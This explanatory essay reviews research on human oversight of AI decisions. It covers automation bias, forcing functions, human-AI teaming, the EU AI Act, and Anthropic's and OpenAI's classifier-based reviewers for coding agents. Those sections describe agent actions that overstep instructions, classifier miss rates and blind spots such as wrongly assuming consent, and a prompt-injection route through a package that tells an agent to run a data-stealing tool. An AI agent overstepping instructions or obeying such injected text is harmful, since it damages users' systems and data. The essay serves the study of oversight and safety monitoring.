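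The house-price results suggest a similar threshold. Showing people evidence for all the prices instead of a recommendation cut their agreement with wrong answers by about 21 percentage points and raised their disagreement with right ones by about 7. If people behaved the same way at other levels of reliability, withholding the recommendation could raise accuracy only if the AI was right less than about three-quarters of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, withholding it would cause about six errors in every 100 decisions and prevent at most two. That would be worthwhile only if the errors it prevented were about three times as serious as the ones it caused. As AI systems become more accurate, fewer decisions will meet that condition.

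This estimate comes from members of the public guessing house prices, and the other comparisons between evidence and recommendations also used short tasks that needed little expertise. Miller designed evaluative AI for experts, who may propose better hypotheses and know which evidence to discount. A dermatologist would ignore a tool that counted the hair around a mark as evidence, while a member of the public might not. The method is also still developing. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal basis for it, in which several AI models could debate the hypotheses, but presents this as a long-term research agenda.

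An AI may also be able to make people think without withholding the answer. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that predicts what a person would probably choose and explains why its own choice differs. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved participants' ability to make decisions on their own more than ordinary explanations did, with no loss of accuracy. However, the system has to predict the user's mistake correctly, and a user in a hurry can still accept the recommendation and skip the explanation.

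## The case for designing person and machine as a team

Forcing functions, source links and questions from an AI all take effect when a person sees the machine's output. Researchers in aviation, defence and human factors think designers should start earlier, with how person and machine divide the work over time. Someone who has spent an hour only watching a machine will probably check its next decision badly, however clear the screen is. The designer therefore has to decide which parts of the job the machine takes, when it hands them back, and what information person and machine each get about the other's work.

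Making an AI system more transparent helps only when a person is paying attention to it, and people with other work to do will often be looking elsewhere. The National Academies review gives this as a reason not to rely on the screen alone.

### Stages and levels of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave designers a way to describe the division of work. They argued that automation changes what people do and doesn't merely replace part of it. Their model splits a task into four stages, and a designer can automate each one a little or a lot. On a hospital ward, the choices might look like this:

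| Stage | A little automation | A lot of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The system displays every reading from the patient's monitors | The system displays only the readings it classes as abnormal |
| Analysing it | The system plots the trend | The system gives a diagnosis |
| Choosing | The system lists possible treatments | The system picks one |
| Acting | The system prepares a drug pump for the nurse to start | The system starts the pump |

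Researchers call the amount of control a machine has over a task its level of automation. When a patient needs treatment, a machine at a low level offers the doctor options, one at a higher level goes ahead unless the doctor objects, and one at the highest level acts without the doctor's input. The level can differ between stages of a task, so a ward could fully automate diagnosis and still leave the treatment to the doctor.

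The coding agent described at the start does much of the work at every stage. It reads the files, works out what is wrong and picks a fix. The approval prompt then lets the developer veto the action, but the developer has done none of the earlier work that would help them decide whether to veto it.

### Why more automation makes takeovers harder

More automation improves results when everything works but can worsen them when something fails. The National Academies review calls this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall. The name comes from a 2014 meta-analysis in which Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more within a stage of a task or extended to later stages.

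For each experiment, Onnasch and colleagues calculated how consistently performance rose or fell with the degree of automation, on a scale from −1 (always fell) to +1 (always rose). The average was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it failed and people had to do the task by hand. These figures don't measure the size of the gains and losses. They found no degree of automation below which people got the benefits without performing worse when the automation failed.

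The trade-off looked steepest where the machine began choosing actions as well as analysing information. In the six experiments that compared the two, the averages were +0.68 and −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose the actions themselves stay aware of the situation, which helps them take over. But only two of the six experiments tested people after a breakdown, so the −0.90 rests on little evidence.

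A breakdown is also easier to notice than a chatbot's typical failure, which is a fluent but wrong answer. Onnasch and colleagues counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness, and their results for awareness were more mixed. It fell with more automation in five of 11 experiments, didn't change in four and improved in two.

From this research, the National Academies committee concludes that AI is most useful, and least likely to leave people out of the loop, when it helps them understand what is going on. The risk of leaving them out is greatest when AI handles a whole function, from gathering data to acting. Intermediate levels of automation help people stay aware, but usually not enough to solve the problem.

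Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think differ in kind from simple ones. Most of the 18 experiments used students. A hospital or power plant would be wise to treat the lumberjack effect as a reason to test how well its own staff take over from automation, rather than as a forecast of their performance.

### Handing work back

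The division of work can change over time. In adaptive allocation, the machine sometimes returns a task to the person, partly to keep the person engaged. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this over three half-hour sessions, using much the same flight tasks as the 1993 complacency experiment. This time the automated system handled engine status, and participants had to notice when it failed.

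In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only those who had been monitoring poorly did so. A control group left the task automated throughout. All the groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the manual period, the first two groups caught significantly more.

This uses people's time better than many kinds of friction do, because they spent those ten minutes on real work. But the experiment ended about 40 minutes after the period of manual work, so it can't show whether one such period would be enough for a working day.

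Designers also have to decide what triggers a handover. A system can return work at set times, after a critical event, or when the person's performance drops. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control*, a study of warship command, describes the aim as keeping the operator's workload within a suitable range, because too little work can be as dangerous as too much.

Alternatively, the person can decide when to switch, which researchers call adaptable automation. According to the National Academies review, the few studies that compare the two approaches generally favour letting the person choose, because people can then prepare for the change. But a busy operator may not have time to switch, and a complacent one may not see a reason to.

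A software team could borrow the idea by having each developer write one change in ten without the agent. The team would lose some of the agent's speed, and a result from engine gauges may not carry over to code. But developers would regularly work on the system whose changes they approve, experience that another approval prompt would not give them.

### Knowing what the other is doing

Members of a good human team can often tell what a colleague needs before being asked. Psychologists attribute this to shared mental models, meaning a similar understanding of the situation, each member's role and what is likely to happen next. The National Academies review cites studies of military teams in training, where members of the most successful teams communicated clearly, helped each other and took on extra tasks when necessary.

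The committee doesn't expect a person and an AI system to outperform either one alone unless the person can predict what the system will do, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time. According to NASA research described in the review, the person and the system should also communicate their goals and reasons to each other. An approval prompt conveys very little of that information, and the agent may never receive the developer's reason for refusing a command.

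In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) found that sharing information is not enough to produce shared understanding. They studied Team Agent, an AI agent that joined the group chats and documents of more than 20 teams at a large technology company, and interviewed 17 people from 11 of those teams. The agent could act without being asked, for example by filing bug reports or scheduling meetings.

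The agent could read the teams' files but often misinterpreted them. It cited old or speculative notes as if they were current, and flagged differences between versions of a document as errors. One morning, developers found a batch of alerts about its comments, and dealing with them took time from their planned work. On another team, it tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs.

Even the agent's emoji reactions confused people. People on one team used reactions to mark messages they had seen or dealt with, so when the agent reacted to a message, colleagues had to work out what it meant. Each of these mistakes took up attention that a well-designed team should save.

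Some interviewees still found the agent very useful, and one called it a "lifesaver". Because Qadri and colleagues deliberately recruited people with both positive and negative views, the interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Participants wanted the agent to prove itself before it was allowed to act more freely, and the researchers recommend gradually expanding what it can do unprompted. A team could then learn where the agent's judgment fails before relying on it.

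### Deliberating before time runs out

Some decisions must be made too quickly for a person to deliberate. When a US Air Force fighter is about to hit the ground, its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes over the controls. The National Academies review notes that people credit the system with saving several lives, although it may also make pilots more complacent. Someone still has to decide how much danger justifies taking control from the pilot, but engineers and pilots can debate that before the flight.

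Teams can prepare whole sequences of action in the same way. In Playbook control, an operator chooses from a set of "plays", templates for reaching particular goals. Suppose a crew plans to search a valley with several drones. Before the flight, the crew picks a search play, marks the areas to avoid, and decides what the drones should do if they lose contact. When rehearsing in a simulator, the crew may find that two drones would return along the same path. During the search, the operator can start the play with one command because the crew has already done most of the thinking.

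Experiments have found that plays reduce workload, even in conditions they weren't designed for. Their effect on operators' awareness is less clear. The committee warns that operators who queue up tasks this way may be less likely to notice when they need to step in. In 2022, it also found that nobody had yet combined plays with more advanced AI, especially deep learning, the technique behind today's language models.

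US policy on autonomous weapons also allows people to exercise judgment in advance. According to the National Academies review, a 2012 Defense Department directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not real-time control. People can exercise that judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A NATO working group set a stricter test, which also requires that a person have time to engage with the system and change its behaviour. A weapon that acts within a second doesn't allow that time at the moment of firing, however carefully its operators planned.

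The same choice arises, less dramatically, with coding agents. Users of Anthropic's agent rejected its plans far more often than its commands. Developers may think harder about a plan because it comes before the work and raises questions they care about. They may also reject more plans simply because plans are more often a matter of taste, and commands usually follow from a plan they have already accepted.

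Moving deliberation earlier works only for situations that someone has foreseen. The drone crew can set a limit for bad weather but not for a hazard nobody has imagined. Planning can also become habitual, as when a crew reuses last month's limits without checking whether they suit a new valley.

### Teammate or tool

Researchers disagree about whether to call the machine a teammate. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of human-AI collaboration, traces the dispute to two computing pioneers of the 1960s. Licklider imagined the computer as a colleague that would join people in making decisions, while Engelbart imagined a set of tools that would extend human abilities under human control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman now argues for a view closer to Engelbart's and wants designers to build "supertools".

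According to the National Academies review, Shneiderman objects that calling AI a "teammate" overstates what designers can deliver and may deceive users. The review's committee agreed that AI systems fell well short of good teammates in 2022, but kept the word because it draws attention to how team members depend on each other. A search dog carries out part of a soldier's mission in a way that a map does not, however heavily the soldier relies on it.

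The word "team" covers such varied arrangements that findings about one may not apply to another. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, examined 53 papers on experiments with human-AI teams and identified five main types. In 34 of the papers, the team was one person and one AI. In 18 studies, the person accepted or rejected a recommendation and made the final decision, much as in the research on explanations and forcing functions. Designers should be cautious about applying results from such pairs to a crew of several people and an agent that acts on its own.

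Calling the machine a teammate and making it act like one may also affect how much people rely on it. The developers of Team Agent gave it a friendly persona. Qadri and colleagues describe a team that gave the agent a name and female pronouns. One member preferred its social manner and trusted it more because it seemed to understand the team, but this manner doesn't show that its bug reports are correct. Someone on another team entirely rejected the idea of the agent as a teammate, saying, "My teammates are humans, Team Agent is not a human."

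Designers can divide the work without settling this dispute. They can plan what the person and the machine will each do, and what information each needs, without giving the machine a personality. That would keep what the committee values in the idea of a team and avoid much of the deception that worries Shneiderman.

### What European law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties. Its rule on human oversight, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for faults, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

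Providers must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. This description clearly covers acting on wrong advice, but it fits less well when an overseer misses a problem that the system failed to flag, because then there is no output to rely on.

The Act adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exemptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. In Skitka's experiment, working in pairs didn't reduce errors. Separate checks may do better, but only if the second person doesn't rely on the first person's approval.

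None of these duties apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in education or asylum decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by EU product-safety law. Systems already in use by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

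In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) fear that providers will try to meet the duty to make people aware of automation bias by just displaying a notice. Skitka's results suggest that this would achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law should require measures that reduce automation bias. Enforcing that would be difficult, because a single wrong decision can't prove bias and many of the decisions have no agreed right answer.

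Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the duty falls on providers, although deployers control many of the causes. A company that sells diagnostic software can design the screen and write the instructions, but the hospital decides how many scans radiologists read in a shift and what other work they must attend to. The Act requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people, but Laux and Ruschemeier also want the technical standards to draw on current research into automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable.

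## The case for delegating routine decisions

Reviewing a plan moves people's thinking earlier in a job. Advocates of delegation also want to remove most of the later decisions. They think attention is scarce and that a system that asks for approval hundreds of times a day uses it on cases that don't need it. They want machines to screen the routine cases so that people see only the few cases that are doubtful or important. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* describes a similar aim for the company's coding agent, which is to let developers move quickly on low-risk actions and to make higher-risk ones explicit.

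The same problem exists outside software. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, notes that radiologists in screening programmes interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. Delegation would reduce the number of cases people have to examine, whereas forcing functions and source links would make them examine each case more closely.

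### How repeated warnings lose their effect

Security researchers were studying habituation long before coding agents existed, because browsers and phones also ask people to approve risky actions. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) explain that people form a mental model of a warning when they first see it and unconsciously compare later warnings with it. When a later warning seems to match, they rely on the model and pay less attention to the screen. Brain scans and eye tracking over a five-day week showed that attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly overnight.

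The researchers then ran a three-week test outside the laboratory, in which 102 participants installed and ranked phone apps from an unfamiliar app store. Before each installation, a notice listed what the app could do. Participants had been told to refuse any app that could, for example, charge purchases to their credit card or record them at any time, and had passed a quiz on these rules. At first they refused 87% of the risky apps. By the end, participants whose notices always looked the same refused 55%, compared with 76% for those whose notices kept changing in appearance.

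Participants saw fewer than five notices a day on average, so people can habituate even when prompts appear less often than in a coding session. They still rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6 out of 7 when the experiment ended. Some may have decided that the notices didn't indicate real risks, since the researchers had assigned the permissions at random and the apps presumably did no visible harm. Varying the look of a prompt slows habituation but doesn't give people a better reason to read it.

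People heed some kinds of warning much more than others. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw during ordinary browsing. Users ignored only 9% to 23% of warnings about malicious software and phishing (sites that trick people into giving away passwords), but Chrome users ignored 70% of warnings that the browser couldn't verify a site's identity. The malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, while the identity warnings often appeared because a harmless site was badly configured.

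How often a warning appeared seemed to matter too. The most common identity warning in Chrome made up 56% of the total, and users clicked through it 82% of the time. They clicked through a rarer warning, about expired certificates, 57% of the time and took longer to do it. Some of these clicks were probably sensible decisions about sites people knew, but Akhawe and Felt still recommend limiting the number of warnings people see.

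Akhawe and Felt also found little sign that extra clicks deter people. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users dismissed the warning more often. The researchers suggest that people decide once and then click as often as they have to. If that also holds for coding agents, adding an "Are you sure?" to an approval prompt would achieve little.

### Replacing the approval prompt

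Anthropic's answer to habituation is auto mode, which became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans in August 2026. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version. The agent could read files and edit the project freely, since developers can review those edits later. Riskier actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, went to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow each one. A fast first pass erred on the side of blocking, and a slower second pass reconsidered whatever the first flagged.

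The classifier received the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations couldn't influence its decision. A developer at an approval prompt can read them and be persuaded to approve.

When Anthropic ran this version on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of a second set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 20 are harmful. At these rates, the classifier would block about 17 of the harmful actions and 40 harmless ones. A person who reviewed only the 57 blocked actions would find that about three in ten were harmful, compared with one in 500 if they reviewed everything. But they would not see the three harmful actions that the classifier missed.

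When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed instead of asking the person. Approval prompts return only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic compared auto mode with human approval by testing both on the same dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for sessions in a purpose-built environment, where each faced one planted dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. The vendor recorded each tester's choice, and approving the command had no effect.

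Testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked it 89% of the time. Anthropic's figures also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

In this setting, requiring human approval as well as auto mode's would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone.

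Habituation explains only part of the testers' poor performance. The share of dangerous commands they caught fell from about 17% to 5% over a session, while auto mode's stayed flat. But they approved about five in six dangerous commands even before they had seen many prompts. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may not have cared. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers from the start, which would exaggerate the decline.

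The testers had little reason to care, because they weren't working in their own code. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier laboratory study of browser warnings in which 46% of participants said they clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's testers may have reasoned the same way. If so, developers would do better on their own projects. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits when customers let it work longer, so an independent test on developers' own code would be more convincing.

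Anthropic's records of real use partly fill this gap, because the developers in them had something to lose. Its researchers had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, the developers had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the kind of work they gave the agent. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either mode causes harm overall.

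Many developers had already stopped reviewing commands by the time Anthropic changed the default. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the agent not to ask again about running commands. Auto mode adds a check for these people, but Anthropic acknowledged in its earlier account that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

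The company's usage figures also suggest that human attention is more useful for reviewing plans than single actions, since users reject plans far more often. The figures don't show whether users catch the errors in those plans.

### The 11% that auto mode missed

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, responded to the results in August 2026. He agreed that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but noted that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

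How much this matters depends on the alternative. The testers let through 86%, so an agent would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands before auto mode let through more than they did. But auto mode would let through more than twice as many as a careful reviewer who catches 95%. Its 11% miss rate was also measured on plainly dangerous commands. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined for the earlier version, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Attentive users should catch this kind of error more easily than a classifier because they know what they meant.

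Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned the outside company Trajectory Labs to test this, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so this test can't show how much the classifier adds. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files with another tool. If that tool secretly steals data, the command that runs it can still look routine.

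Willison would rather run agents without access to any data or tools that could cause harm. Mistakes by reviewers, whether people or classifiers, would then do less harm. However, according to Anthropic, developers must configure this isolation for each new capability, and any task that needs network access breaks it.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems customers depend on. This fits the case for delegation, which would save attention for such decisions. But with fewer approval prompts, users have to notice on their own that a change is high-stakes, and they can't do that if they have left the agent to work overnight.

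OpenAI has made a similar change to its Codex agent. In the mode described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a second agent approves or denies actions that would cross a set boundary. According to OpenAI, sessions in this mode stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. The reviewing agent approves around 99% of the actions it sees, compared with 97% for Claude Code users. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless, and the only way to tell which reviewer is paying attention is to check whether it catches planted or known errors. OpenAI warns in its *Auto-review* documentation that the system can still make mistakes, especially in adversarial or unusual situations.

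### Sorting mammograms

The best evidence for sorting cases by machine comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results for nearly 106,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read each scan without AI, the standard practice. For the others, an AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

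| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed after a clear screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The detection rates in the first row come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. That analysis also found that AI support cut the number of readings by 44%. The difference in the last row could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to rule out an increase of 20% or more in these later cancers, known as interval cancers. None of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

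Radiologists found more cancers while doing a little over half as many readings. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the sorting, because the AI also helped with detection. Still, the result is evidence against the fear that a single radiologist with an AI assistant would become careless enough to cancel the benefit.

The trial tested a cautious form of delegation, since a radiologist still read every scan. Springer Medicine reported that 208 of the 244 cancers found with AI support in the interim results came from scans that scored 10. The other 36, about 15%, came from the routine group, and screening would have missed them if the hospital had left that group entirely to the machine.

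The score is also a weaker guide to the cancers that screening misses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study with Norwegian data, examined earlier scans from women who later developed interval cancers. The AI version used in the Swedish trial gave 45% of these scans a score of 10. Under the Swedish rule, the other 55% would have gone to a single reader. Radiologists had not caught these cancers at screening anyway, and some may not have been visible, but a hospital that examines high-scoring scans most closely will give most of these scans less scrutiny.

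### Does a person improve on the machine's decision?

Delegation makes most sense where a person's involvement adds nothing or makes the result worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, a gap researchers usually consider small.

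The average hides a large difference. When the AI was better alone, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI. When the person was better alone, the combination beat both by 0.46. Two tasks from one set of experiments show the pattern. The AI was right 73% of the time in each:

| Share correct | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
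| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, giving people the final say on every decision reduces accuracy on tasks where the AI is clearly better, and the number of such tasks is growing.

That is an argument against one way of combining people and AI, in which the person sees the AI's output and then decides. More than 95% of the systems in the analysis worked this way. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Their combined result was positive (0.22) but could easily be due to chance. Rare disasters also have little effect on average performance, though they are often the reason for keeping a person involved.

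Newer evidence points the same way. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that finds new experiments on generative AI and adds them to a running analysis, which covered 420 papers by October 2026. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on the small share of results that included AI working alone. Dividing the work between person and AI was associated with better results, though the researchers caution that other features of those experiments could explain this. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the agents' work.

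There are exceptions. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, even though GPT-4o was much stronger than the other model tested.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think people could do better than the experiments suggest. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. When people saw AI explanations but got no such feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people had both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better, by 0.30, though the estimate is uncertain. None of the experiments directly compared feedback with no feedback, so the difference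 may have other causes.

If Berger and colleagues are right, people never had a fair chance to learn some of the tasks that now seem ready for delegation. Delegating them could make the problem permanent, because people get no feedback on cases they don't see.

### Who answers for errors nobody saw?

An approval prompt at least ties each decision to a person. *Augmentation or erosion?* observes that an identified, licensed clinician is accountable for a diagnosis made without an algorithm, whereas responsibility for an algorithm's output is spread across its developers, the organisation that deploys it and its users. Delegation makes users harder to blame, because they may never have seen the case.

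Delegating approvals loses less accountability when people were already approving without reading. The developer who approved the fiftieth command without reading it is formally responsible, but that approval protected nobody. An organisation could instead hold someone responsible for setting the rules, such as which actions the classifier must always block and which cases must go to a person. Whoever sets the rules makes fewer decisions and has time to think about them. Auto mode partly allows this, since customers can add their own list of actions that it must never permit.

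Whoever is responsible also needs to know how many errors get through. In breast screening, most missed cancers eventually cause symptoms and a doctor diagnoses them, so the Swedish researchers could count them. Software teams can't count their errors this way, because they may never trace a leaked password to the command that exposed it.

A team can estimate how often unreviewed actions are harmful by checking a random sample of them. If it checks 300 and finds none harmful, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 are harmful, it would need to check about 3,000 and again find none. That is far less work than reviewing every action, but an auditor who reads 3,000 harmless commands is as likely to stop paying attention as the developer was.

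Planting errors in the sample would show whether the auditor is still reading. *Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri's poster for the 2026 DEF CON security conference, proposes a similar test for people who approve an agent's actions. Before approving an action, they type what they expect the agent to do, and the test compares this with what it does. Some actions contain planted misbehaviour, such as a hidden change to a setting. The test counts how often people catch these and how often they object to harmless requests, so nobody can score well by approving or refusing everything.

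## Does forced reflection repay its cost?

A forcing step slows down every decision, including the many where the AI is right, while an audit of sampled cases leaves most decisions alone. Advocates of delegation see most of the effort a forcing step adds as waste, while advocates of forced thinking see it as necessary to catch errors. Who is right depends largely on how often the AI errs and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

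Forcing helps people reject wrong advice, but it also makes some of them reject right advice, and it takes time. For an average decision:

*net value = (chance the AI is wrong × gain in accuracy when it is wrong × cost of missing its error) − (chance the AI is right × loss of accuracy when it is right × cost of rejecting good advice) − cost of the time*

### Break-even in the meal experiment

The averages that Buçinca and colleagues published for their meal experiment are enough for a rough estimate. On the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who removed the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. Yet accuracy across all the meals was 56% without forcing and 57% with it, so forcing must have done some harm when the AI was right:

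- Without forcing, accuracy when the AI was right was (56 − 0.25 × 8) ÷ 0.75 = 72%.
- With forcing, it was (57 − 0.25 × 27) ÷ 0.75 = 67%.

Forcing therefore gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about five when it was right. If both kinds of mistake cost the same and time is free, it breaks even at an error rate of 5 ÷ (19 + 5), or about 21%. Below that rate, it pays only if missing an AI error is worse than rejecting good advice:

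| AI's error rate | Right answers gained per 1,000 decisions | Right answers lost per 1,000 decisions | Cost of a missed error, relative to a needless rejection, at which forcing breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 47.5 | 37.5 | 0.8 times |
| 10% | 19 | 45 | 2.4 times |
| 5% | 9.5 | 47.5 | 5 times |
| 2% | 3.8 | 49 | 13 times |

Some decisions easily meet the condition in the last row. Approving a command that deletes a customer database could do thousands of times as much harm as refusing a safe command, which the developer can run a minute later. Medical decisions may not meet it, because a doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis can do as much harm as one who accepts a wrong one. When the AI is usually right, high stakes alone don't justify forced reflection, because one kind of mistake has to be much worse than the other.

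Buçinca and colleagues did not make this calculation, and the averages behind it are imprecise. The difference between 56% and 57% was not statistically significant. Rounding alone could put the break-even point anywhere from about 16% to 25%, and with sampling error the true loss could be zero or as much as ten points. The stricter test, which also required the right replacement, gives a higher break-even error rate of about 44%, because accuracy rose from 3% to 9% when the AI was wrong but fell from 35% to 33% overall.

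The calculation also assumes that the gains and losses would stay the same at other error rates. People who rarely see the AI fail may be less alert, which would make the gain smaller. On the other hand, the meal task may have been a poor setting for forced thinking. Participants without AI found the right ingredient 42% of the time, while someone who accepted every AI suggestion would have found it 75% of the time, well above the rate for either group that had the AI's help. Forced thinking should work better where people outperform the AI, which is also where Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI work best together.

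### The price in time

One of the forcing designs made people wait 30 seconds for each suggestion, or 50 minutes per 100 meals. If that design did as well as the average of the three, those 50 minutes produced one extra right answer. If people's time is worth $30 an hour, that answer would have to be worth at least $25 to justify the wait.

Answering first can take even longer, because people must do the whole task before the AI can save them any work. Chen and Gero cite research in which a language model's suggestions made expert annotators more than twice as fast but also moved their decisions closer to the model's. Having the experts label everything themselves first would keep their judgments independent but lose nearly all of the time saved.

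Chen and Gero also tried hiding each chatbot reply for a long time. They dropped the idea before their experiment because the wait seemed too long for a short exchange and might feel like a punishment. A 30-second pause adds little to the time a mortgage decision takes, but many chatbot questions take less than 30 seconds to ask and answer.

### Who gains and who loses

The balance may also differ between people. Participants high in need for cognition gained 21 points when the AI was wrong and lost about four when it was right, while those low in it gained 17 and lost about seven. By the same arithmetic, the break-even error rate is about 17% for the high scorers and about 29% for the low scorers. These gaps could be due to chance, but they suggest that forcing may make some people miss more of the AI's good advice than others.

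*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason. Participants chose exercises for fictional people, and on some questions they had to click a button to see the AI's advice. Those high in need for cognition clicked 52% of the time, compared with 21% for those low in it. For people who seldom click, a button meant to encourage thought mostly hides the advice, whether right or wrong.

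In the larger of their two main experiments, some participants saw the AI's explanation on every question but not its recommendation. Those low in need for cognition learned more about the task this way than with both the explanation and the recommendation, but they also followed the AI more often when it was wrong. Thinking harder about an AI's reasons can evidently lead people to accept its conclusion. The net-value formula also leaves out the benefit of what people learn.

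### Forcing steps that didn't help

Some tests have found no benefit from forced reflection even when the AI is wrong. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with an AI's recommendations. None of three forcing designs reduced the bias that the recommendations introduced, and they did least for people low in need for cognition.

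Forced reflection may fail here because thinking harder about one patient can't reveal this kind of error. A warning of violence can look reasonable in a single case, and the bias may appear only when someone compares many cases. In the meal experiment, by contrast, people could see the rice in the picture.

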